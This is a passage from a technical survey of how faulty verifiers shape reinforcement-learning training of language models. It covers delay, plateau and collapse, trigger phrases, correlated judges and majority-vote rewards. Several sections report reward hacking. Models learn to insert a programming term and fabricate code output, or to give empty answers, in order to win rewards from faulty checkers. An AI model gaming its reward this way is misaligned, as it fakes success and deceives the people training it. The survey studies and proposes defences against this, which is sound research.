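Youden's index stays positive throughout, so random errors at the same rates would only slow learning. But with the phrase, training starts to lower true quality while the index is still about 0.55. Chojecki describes this kind of decline in general terms as a limit on long-run improvement, where the alignment coefficient decays as the loop optimizes its own score instead of true quality.

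Larger batches and shorter steps do not correct these errors, because the errors bias the direction of the average update. Wider sampling can even do harm. Selection needs varied outputs to work, but more variety also means that outputs the verifier overrates turn up sooner. A phrase that occurs in one answer in 10,000 has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 100 batches of 256 answers, and is almost certain to appear with ten times as many samples.

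Whether a generator discovers a verifier error is partly luck, so similar runs can end very differently. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems with a language-model judge collapsed, mostly to empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these exactly, so the researchers could measure true quality at every step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four attempts at each. In each run, they added one kind of error to the exact checker. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 further problems. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

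| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
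| Accepts any answer with a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a *delay*, true quality rises more slowly but approaches the level of error-free training, although one OLMo run ended 13.5 points short. In a *plateau*, true quality stops rising well below that level. In a *collapse*, it falls, here to almost zero.

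Training with the 10% tolerance plateaued because the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50, so most groups had equal rewards and gave no update. The model kept what it had learned because approximate answers still required mostly correct arithmetic. In the polite-word case, the model also mostly reasoned correctly after adding the word at the start.

The programming term had a different effect because the model learned to write code and make up its output, instead of inserting the term into an otherwise normal solution. The verifier rewarded this, so it replaced the step-by-step arithmetic that had produced correct answers. The false positive rate was very low at the start, so an audit before training would have made the verifier look nearly perfect.

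A verifier that makes fewer errors can also do more damage. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerated range, so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right number. The initial false positive rate fell, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range pushed the model towards consistently high or consistently low answers.

The same verifier can harm one generator but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, never wrote the programming term during training, so it learned as if the checker had no errors. But when the checker accepted near misses, this model collapsed at every threshold except the tightest, 0.01%, while the other two models only plateaued. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them probably did little to improve it.

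The main pattern held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, all the evidence comes from a single arithmetic task with errors that the researchers designed.

### Which triggers cause a collapse

To explain why some triggers cause a collapse and others a plateau, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take all outputs that contain the trigger and average the weights that these outputs would receive in training if the verifier made no errors:

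*C*(*t*) = average true advantage of the outputs that contain trigger *t*.

A negative value means that outputs with the trigger are correct less often than average. For example, at a hit rate of 20% with large groups, a value of −0.13 means that about 15% of outputs with the trigger are correct.

They measured the conditional advantage of three-word phrases in 10,240 answers from the untrained OLMo model. Then they trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. The table gives four of the results.

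| Type of phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the instructions | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Announces a check | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| Begins an addition | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| Continues an addition | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |

Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common, but if they were rare they usually died out and did little harm. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first, because they spread along with correct answers.

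It is more accurate to treat initial frequency and conditional advantage separately. Initial frequency largely determines whether a harmful behaviour spreads, and the sign of the conditional advantage determines whether the model loses its ability or merely stops improving. Gupta and Joshi say the loss of accuracy follows the product of the two. Egashira and colleagues name both factors but give no such formula, and the product does not put these four phrases in the right order. From lowest to highest, the products are −0.017, −0.008, +0.011 and +0.033, while the final rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68, respectively.

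A rare harmful phrase can die out even though every answer containing it earns the full reward. Correct answers earn the same reward, and if they are more common at the start, their typical wording probably displaces the phrase. The phrase also loses its advantage over other answers as accuracy rises.

The method has practical limits as a forecast because calculating a conditional advantage requires a trusted verifier and a list of suspected triggers. It was also tested only on phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of the untrained model's answers, with one training run per phrase.

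### How often a trusted check must replace the faulty one

Training favours a trigger less if it works only some of the time. If it works with probability *r* and the answers containing it are always wrong, those answers receive an average reward of *r*, so training favours the trigger only while *r* is greater than the fraction of other answers that are correct. A trigger that works half the time therefore loses its advantage once the model solves more than half of the problems without it, whereas one that always works never loses its advantage completely.

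The experiments agree with this calculation. When the programming term worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover around step 100. When the term worked half the time, the model did not exploit it and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. The lower average reward is a better explanation, because conditional advantage depends only on true rewards and is therefore the same however often the trigger works.

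Using a trusted verifier on some of the steps similarly reduces the trigger's average reward. Egashira and colleagues found that with one trusted step in ten, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. When the trigger was the programming term, one in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took a trusted check on every second step. In most of these runs, the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so only the trusted steps still influenced what the model learned.

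A trainer usually chooses a faulty verifier because the trusted one takes too many resources to run, so using the trusted one to check every second step may not be feasible. The trainer can instead repair the faulty verifier. In their study of runs that collapsed onto empty answers, Gupta and Joshi report that training the judge further on inputs that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two sets of problems. But a new search still found inputs that made the repaired judges accept 9 to 31% of wrong answers.

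### Repeatable errors that did little harm

Systematic false negatives are usually less dangerous because the model can earn the full reward only with correct answers. If the checker rejects one format, the model can switch to another, as both models did in the arithmetic experiment. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English, which gave it a false negative rate close to 100% at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add text that confused the language detector. Both models then learned the arithmetic, but after a longer delay.

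If a verifier rejects correct answers across a whole subject, the model cannot avoid the error and gets no useful signal on that subject. Even avoidable wrongful rejections can lower accuracy in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which repairing a mathematics checker's wrongful rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that such rejections hold training back more as the model gets stronger. This may be partly because a stronger model writes more correct answers for the checker to reject.

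Some systematic false positives also do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring verifier errors and fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in advance. The original MBPP programming tasks have about three tests each, and a later project added about a hundred more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks with either the original tests or the extra ones as the verifier, for five 400-step runs each.

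The runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. They scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out tasks, which Zhang graded with the extra tests, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The inflated reward therefore had little or no effect on ability. But training raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so a gap of 0.75 points would be a considerable part of the gain.

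False positives did not take over, apparently because the model had no general trick to learn. The untrained model already wrote most of the characteristic wrong programs that passed. In the largest group of persistent errors, Zhang found 55 genuinely wrong programs, all different. A program that exploits a gap in one task's tests does not help with another task, unlike a keyword that works everywhere. Correct and wrong programs that passed also earned the same reward, so training did not favour the wrong ones.

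The share of rewards that went to false positives also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test could easily have missed a moderate rise for one of them. A larger model might still find a strategy that works across many weak test suites.

Zhang could predict which tasks would produce false rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. The rank correlation between this share and false rewards during training was 0.80. A check of every false positive showed that only about half were wrong programs. The rest had other causes, such as faulty extra tests, so the stricter verifier also needed an audit.

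### Whether accuracy on a test set predicts the result of training

Developers often choose a verifier by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares this accuracy with training results. Its main test set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and the judge sees a reference answer. Because half the answers are correct, Youden's index is twice the accuracy minus 1 if every verdict is either "accept" or "reject". The paper then uses several verifiers, including four language-model judges, to train Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems.

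| Judge | Accuracy | Youden's index | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 0.22 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 0.62 | Worse than at the start |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 0.84 | Improved |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 0.90 | Improved |

The last column follows Gupta and Joshi's summary. Yan and colleagues write only that weaker judges may make the model worse. Four judges are also too few to show where between 81% and 92% the change occurs.

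Random errors should only slow learning, so they cannot easily explain a decline when the index is 0.62. Either the judge made systematic errors that training reinforced, or it was much less accurate on the model's own answers than on the test set. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline to biased rewards, which fits either explanation.

A large difference in verifier accuracy can also have little effect on training. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to compare answers with a reference. The 3-billion-parameter version classified 97.3% of test answers correctly, compared with 65.9% for Math-Verify, a widely used rule-based checker. But Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify to supply the training reward improved results by only 0.8 points.

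Part of the accuracy gap comes from question types that Math-Verify handles badly, such as multiple choice. On mathematics questions, Math-Verify was right 86.7% of the time and xVerify 96.2%, so the relevant gap would be much smaller if the training problems were mathematical. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model also learned to put its final answer in a form that Math-Verify recognizes, which removed some of the false negatives that had lowered Math-Verify's test score.

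Adapting the format may not be enough when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared three verifiers as rewards for Qwen3-4B and found that a strong language-model verifier mattered much more on such problems. Math-Verify was right in only 6% of 168 difficult comparisons, although the researchers had selected cases where it disagreed with a strong judge.

A more accurate verifier can also be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues found that language-model verifiers were considerably more accurate than rules at grading fixed answers, but that models learned to exploit them during training, particularly when the verifiers had been fine-tuned for the task. Gupta and Joshi report that with one such verifier, the training reward diverged from true quality only near step 450, so a shorter run would have looked safe.

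Test-set accuracy can rule out very poor verifiers, but it cannot show whether the generator will learn to exploit the verifier's errors. Models wrote the test answers before this verifier rewarded them, whereas training shifts the generator towards whatever the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training, and recording a trusted score alongside the training reward. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score stalls or falls, the generator has probably learned to trigger a verifier error.

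## When generator and verifier share their mistakes

A model usually has to learn what triggers a verifier's systematic false positives before it can exploit them. If the verifier shares the generator's mistakes, the generator doesn't need to learn this, because it already writes the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This is most likely when the same model generates and verifies. A model that misses a boundary case when it solves a problem will often miss it again when it checks the solution.

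### How shared errors reduce a verifier's value

Suppose a generator answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and a verifier judges 80 of the 100 answers correctly. The value of the verifier depends on which 20 answers it misjudges. The *error correlation*, *r*, is 0 if the verifier's mistakes are independent of the generator's and 1 if the verifier misjudges exactly the answers that are wrong.

| | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
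|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Correct answers rejected | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Youden's index | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The verifier is 80% accurate in every column. With independent errors, filtering raises the share of correct answers from 80% to 94%. If the errors are identical, the verifier accepts every answer and the share stays at 80%. When generator and verifier have the same error rate ε, Youden's index is (1 − 2ε)(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors.

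Even if the generator and verifier have different error rates, a higher correlation between their mistakes lowers the accuracy of accepted answers, as long as the rates add up to less than 100%. Youden's index falls only if the generator is right more than half the time. For a weaker generator it rises, because a higher correlation means that fewer of the verifier's mistakes fall on correct answers.

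### The Hallucination Barrier

Chojecki uses the term "Hallucination Barrier" for the difficulty that a model faces when it judges its own answers. The corollary assumes that the average update still points along the true gradient (ρ ≈ 1) and that the generator and verifier noises have the same variance. With one SNR for both roles, the Variance Inequality becomes

2/SNR < 2/(η*L*) − 1.

Under these assumptions, the SNR only has to exceed 0.11 when η*L* = 0.1, and 0.01 when the steps are a tenth as long. These low thresholds weaken Chojecki's argument that a model with a modest SNR rarely satisfies the condition at realistic step sizes, and that self-correction therefore tends to stall or collapse.

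Chojecki also writes that the two roles inherit the same noise, although the inequality treats the noises as uncorrelated. If they were identical, their sum would have four times the variance of either one, instead of twice. That would raise the required SNR to 0.21, and shorter steps would again be enough.

Shared mistakes can make ρ zero or negative, and then shorter steps cannot help. Chojecki notes elsewhere in the paper that a self-judging verifier inherits the generator's blind spots, which is hard to reconcile with a ρ close to 1. If both SNRs are 0.1, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.3 cuts the gain at the best step size from 4.8% to 0.4% of the noise-free pace.

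One remedy Chojecki proposes is a "cold" verifier, which is the same model run at a lower temperature so that it picks words less randomly. In a simple mathematical model, the variance of the verdicts falls with the square of the temperature. This makes the verdicts more consistent but not more accurate. A verifier that passes a certain wrong answer 60% of the time at normal temperature may pass it every time at a low temperature.

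More computation may not stop a verifier from approving mistakes. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2026), Andrade, Cha and colleagues tested models from at least 13 families as judges of agents that browse websites, operate computers or control robots. The judges strongly tended to approve the agents' actions even when they were wrong, and this tendency persisted when the judges used more computation.

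### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced a measure of what a verifier adds to a particular generator. Their *generation-verification gap* is the average quality of the generator's outputs after the verifier has filtered or reweighted them, minus their average quality before. In the table above, the gap is 14 points with independent errors, 6 points at *r* = 0.5 and zero with identical errors. For a verifier that accepts a share *a* of all answers, at a hit rate of *p*, the gap equals

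*p*(1 − *p*) · *J* / *a*.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers per question and having a model judge each answer once. When they paired different models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, the gap grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. They attribute the shrinkage to larger generators making errors that are harder to detect, but part of it is arithmetic. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones has a gap of 30 points when 50% of the generator's answers are correct, but only 7 points when 90% are.

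The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions, it stayed below 1 point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that has not learned a fact cannot use it to check an answer, so it makes the same mistakes as generator and verifier. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 9% and had a gap of 17 points, but the smaller ones had almost no gap. Checking a sudoku is much easier in principle than solving one, but the smaller models could not do it reliably.

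When Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen-1.5 models on answers the models had generated and accepted themselves, the generation-verification gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds. The rate was similar for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The retrained models also solved fewer problems when given many attempts at each. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may fail to recognize rare correct answers and so converge on wrong ones.

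Newer models still have trouble recognizing their own correct answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini eight attempts at each of 86 competition mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a correct one on only 41.9%. Its choices achieved 36% of the improvement possible with perfect choices, compared with 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash. The shortfall in percentage points was larger for the stronger generator, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

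### When the gains stop

*Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the gap between solver and verifier closes during training. Its measure of ability is *uncertainty*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer. The solver's uncertainty, *S*, is the average for a single sampled answer. The verifier's uncertainty, *V*, is the average for the answer the model selects from several samples, using its own scores and probabilities. Training makes the selected answers more likely.

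The model assumes that both uncertainties fall at rates that depend on the gap *G* = *S* − *V*:

d*S*/d*t* = −α(*kG* − *b*) and d*V*/d*t* = −β(*kG* − *b*),

where α is larger than β because the solver improves faster. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and the gains stop when it reaches *b*/*k*, which need not be zero. By then, the solver's uncertainty has fallen by

α/(α − β) · (*G*₀ − *b*/*k*),

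where *G*₀ is the initial gap. If *G*₀ is 0.4 and *b*/*k* is 0.1, a verifier that does not improve allows a total reduction of 0.3. A verifier that improves half as fast as the solver keeps the gap open longer and allows 0.6.

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten epochs (passes through the training data) with the small model Phi-4-mini, and the curves explained more than 90% of the variation. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because many processes that level off look exponential. Uncertainty also measures confidence rather than correctness, so a model that grew more confident in its mistakes would produce similar curves. Accuracy did rise in these runs, from 30% to 44% on mathematics problems.

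The equations imply that outside data can raise the final level by improving the verifier. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with 3,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 49.2% to an average of 51.4%. Its accuracy on school word problems fell from 87.0% to 85.8%, but there the outside answers had made the selected answers 1.6 points less accurate before training.

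### Wrong labels drawn from the model's own errors

An answer key can also share the generator's mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 12,769 problems labeled with wrong answers the same model had written. They first removed the 16.4% of supposedly wrong answers that were actually correct, which earlier studies had left in.

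The average training reward was 2.5 times as high as with correct labels, because the model already tended to give the labelled answers. Accuracy ended 9 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10 points lower on other competition problems. Zhu and Kang describe a "confirmation bias loop", in which easy rewards for familiar mistakes discourage the model from trying anything else. The trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one when both had several attempts per problem.

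With these labels, a correct answer never earned a reward, so Youden's index was negative. In Rad and colleagues' experiment with random errors, a negative index led to collapse. Here, single-attempt accuracy still ended slightly above the untrained model's. The model probably improved partly by learning the answer format, since rewarding the format alone worked at least as well. A wrong label for one problem also may not teach the model a mistake that carries over to other problems.

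Random labels harm a model more than labels that match its own errors, but they are easier to detect. When Zhu and Kang used random integers as labels, accuracy fell 7 to 28 points below the untrained model's, even though they stopped training early. A model can rarely match a random integer, so the trainer would see a low reward and could tell that something was wrong. When the labels are drawn from the model's own errors, the reward is high and training appears to be working.

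Known corrections for noise did not help. With half of the labels wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO all ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct labels. One was Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which Zhu and Kang gave the true error rates. It assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass, but here the model's most common mistakes passed most often.

### Majority votes as rewards

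Some methods reward whichever answer the model gives most often instead of using an answer key. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a problem, 20 give the same wrong answer, 10 give the correct one, and the other 70 are scattered among other wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but 70% of the rewards are right, because the scattered answers correctly receive no reward. Youden's index is still −0.22, so training moves towards the most common wrong answer. If that answer later makes up 90 of 100 attempts and the correct answer 2, the average reward will have risen from 0.2 to 0.9, while the share of right rewards will have fallen from 70% to 8%.

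Gupta and Joshi report the same pattern in real training. At the start of one run, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the majority labels were. In another, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In a third, the accuracy of the model's answers dropped from 44% to 2.4% as its reward increased.

Majority voting can also raise average accuracy while reducing coverage. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, and on the second problem one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If training makes the majority answer certain on both, average accuracy rises from 45% to 50%, but the model can no longer solve the second problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which three models trained this way lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned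 to solve only 0.7% more, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

The method can work on small sets of problems. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%, although Gupta and Joshi warn that the model's training data may have included the problems. In one study they cite, every self-generated reward led to collapse on large training sets, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps.

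### Measuring alignment with a separate verifier

A verifier from another developer can also move the updates in the wrong direction. *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (Lin, 2026) measured this for models that answer questions about images. A Qwen model wrote four responses to each question, and a Gemini model scored them. Training then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the best-scoring response more likely relative to the worst-scoring one.

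Lin defines *gradient fidelity* as the cosine between the update from the verifier's preferences and the update from correct preferences on the same questions. For Qwen3-VL-4B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cosine was 0.76 on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, and 0.29 on MMMU, which covers many college subjects. Held-out accuracy rose by 8 points on MathVista and fell by 0.8 on MMMU.

In 12% of the MMMU training pairs, the verifier preferred a wrong response to a correct one. At the start of training, such a pair produces exactly the opposite of the correct update. In another 47% of pairs, both responses were wrong, so the model learned to prefer one mistake to another.

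Lin tested six combinations on MMMU. The last column shows the results of training only on pairs whose preferred response had a verifier score of at least 0.9.

| Generator | Verifier | Preferred responses that were correct | Held-out change | Held-out change, confident pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | +0.7 | +1.3 |
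| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | −2.3 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | −4.9 | −2.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro picked correct responses more often with every generator, but training with it gave slightly worse results for two of the three. These results show that a more accurate verifier is not reliably safer. They do not show that it does more harm, because with 200 test questions, differences of about a point could easily be chance.

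When Lin instead tested the models on the training questions, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points, whereas on held-out questions it fell by an average of 1.4. The verifier caused only part of this difference. Even training on correct preferences raised held-out accuracy by just 0.8 points, because what the models learned on the training questions hardly transferred to new ones.

### Why nine judges can count as two

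Chojecki's theorem that *M* judges cut the verifier's variance *M*-fold requires their errors to be independent. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is 1/*M* + (1 − 1/*M*)*r* times that of one judge. It cannot fall below *r* times the original, however many judges there are. The panel is worth as much as

*M* / [1 + (*M* − 1)*r*]

independent judges.

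*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine models from seven families. The models judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the MNLI data, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. The table compares majority votes with the accuracy that Kohli predicts for independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

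| Data | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap to the prediction for independent errors, even when the weighting method had access to the correct answers.

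Two features of the study may make panels look worse than they are in practice. It compares them with the best single judge, which a user without the right answers could not identify. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the apparent shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. However, the panel was also worth only two votes on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two responses.

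Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42 on RewardBench, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Two judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones at a correlation of 0.42 and to 1.9 at 0.07, although the open-weight judges were less accurate. The study does not identify the cause. Mislabelled test items could contribute, since every good judge would appear to get them wrong.

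Different ways of questioning one model can also be partly independent. Song and colleagues had the largest Qwen-2 model judge answers in three ways, and each produced a gap of 2.1 to 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three checks raised the gap to 3.7 points.

### Occasional outside checks

An outside check is useful even if it is weak or rare, because its errors have a different source. Gupta and Joshi describe three ways to add one to majority-vote training:

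- A system that tested the majority answer with a proof in Lean scored about as well as training with correct labels. One model averaged 35.40% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56%.
- Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when it chose them at random.
- A tool-based checker improved on plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25 to 39% of the answers it accepted were correct. It helped when its verdicts adjusted the weight of each vote, but discarding the answers it rejected did harm.

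The results for the tool-based checker fit the odds formula for filtering. If only a small share of accepted answers are correct, the cause may be a low hit rate, so the verdict can still be useful evidence. A strict filter also removes every correct answer the checker fails to recognize, but a weighted vote can still select one of them.

### Training a verifier with reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, reduce the shared errors by giving the verifier more information during training. A model that overlooks a flaw in its own solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. They therefore train one copy of the model, the student, to write the same feedback as another copy, the teacher. The student gets only the problem and the attempt, while the teacher also gets a reference solution.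 They also reward the student for correct verdicts. After training, the student can verify solutions without a reference.

They tested the student in a loop where Qwen3-8B writes a solution, receives a verdict and feedback, and revises the solution for up to 20 rounds. On math problems the model had solved in fewer than 20% of attempts, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions the model had never solved in the initial test, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, while the untrained one raised it only to 2.1%. With an untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, which is what shared errors would produce.

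Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier to train the generator. They started with a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and trained it to revise its solutions using the verifier's feedback, rewarding it for correct final answers. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of difficult mathematics problems.

| Generator training | First attempt, no verifier | After 20 rounds |
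|---|---|---|
| RLVR until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Further training with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Further training with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The generator's first attempts improved by about 30%, although training rewarded only the final revision. Running ordinary RLVR for the same number of extra steps brought no gain. Most of the improvement in first attempts also occurred when the generator used its own feedback, so it came mainly from practising revision rather than from the better verifier. The better verifier made more difference over repeated rounds. In both cases an answer key supplied the reward, so the generator was not rewarded for a wrong answer that it judged correct.
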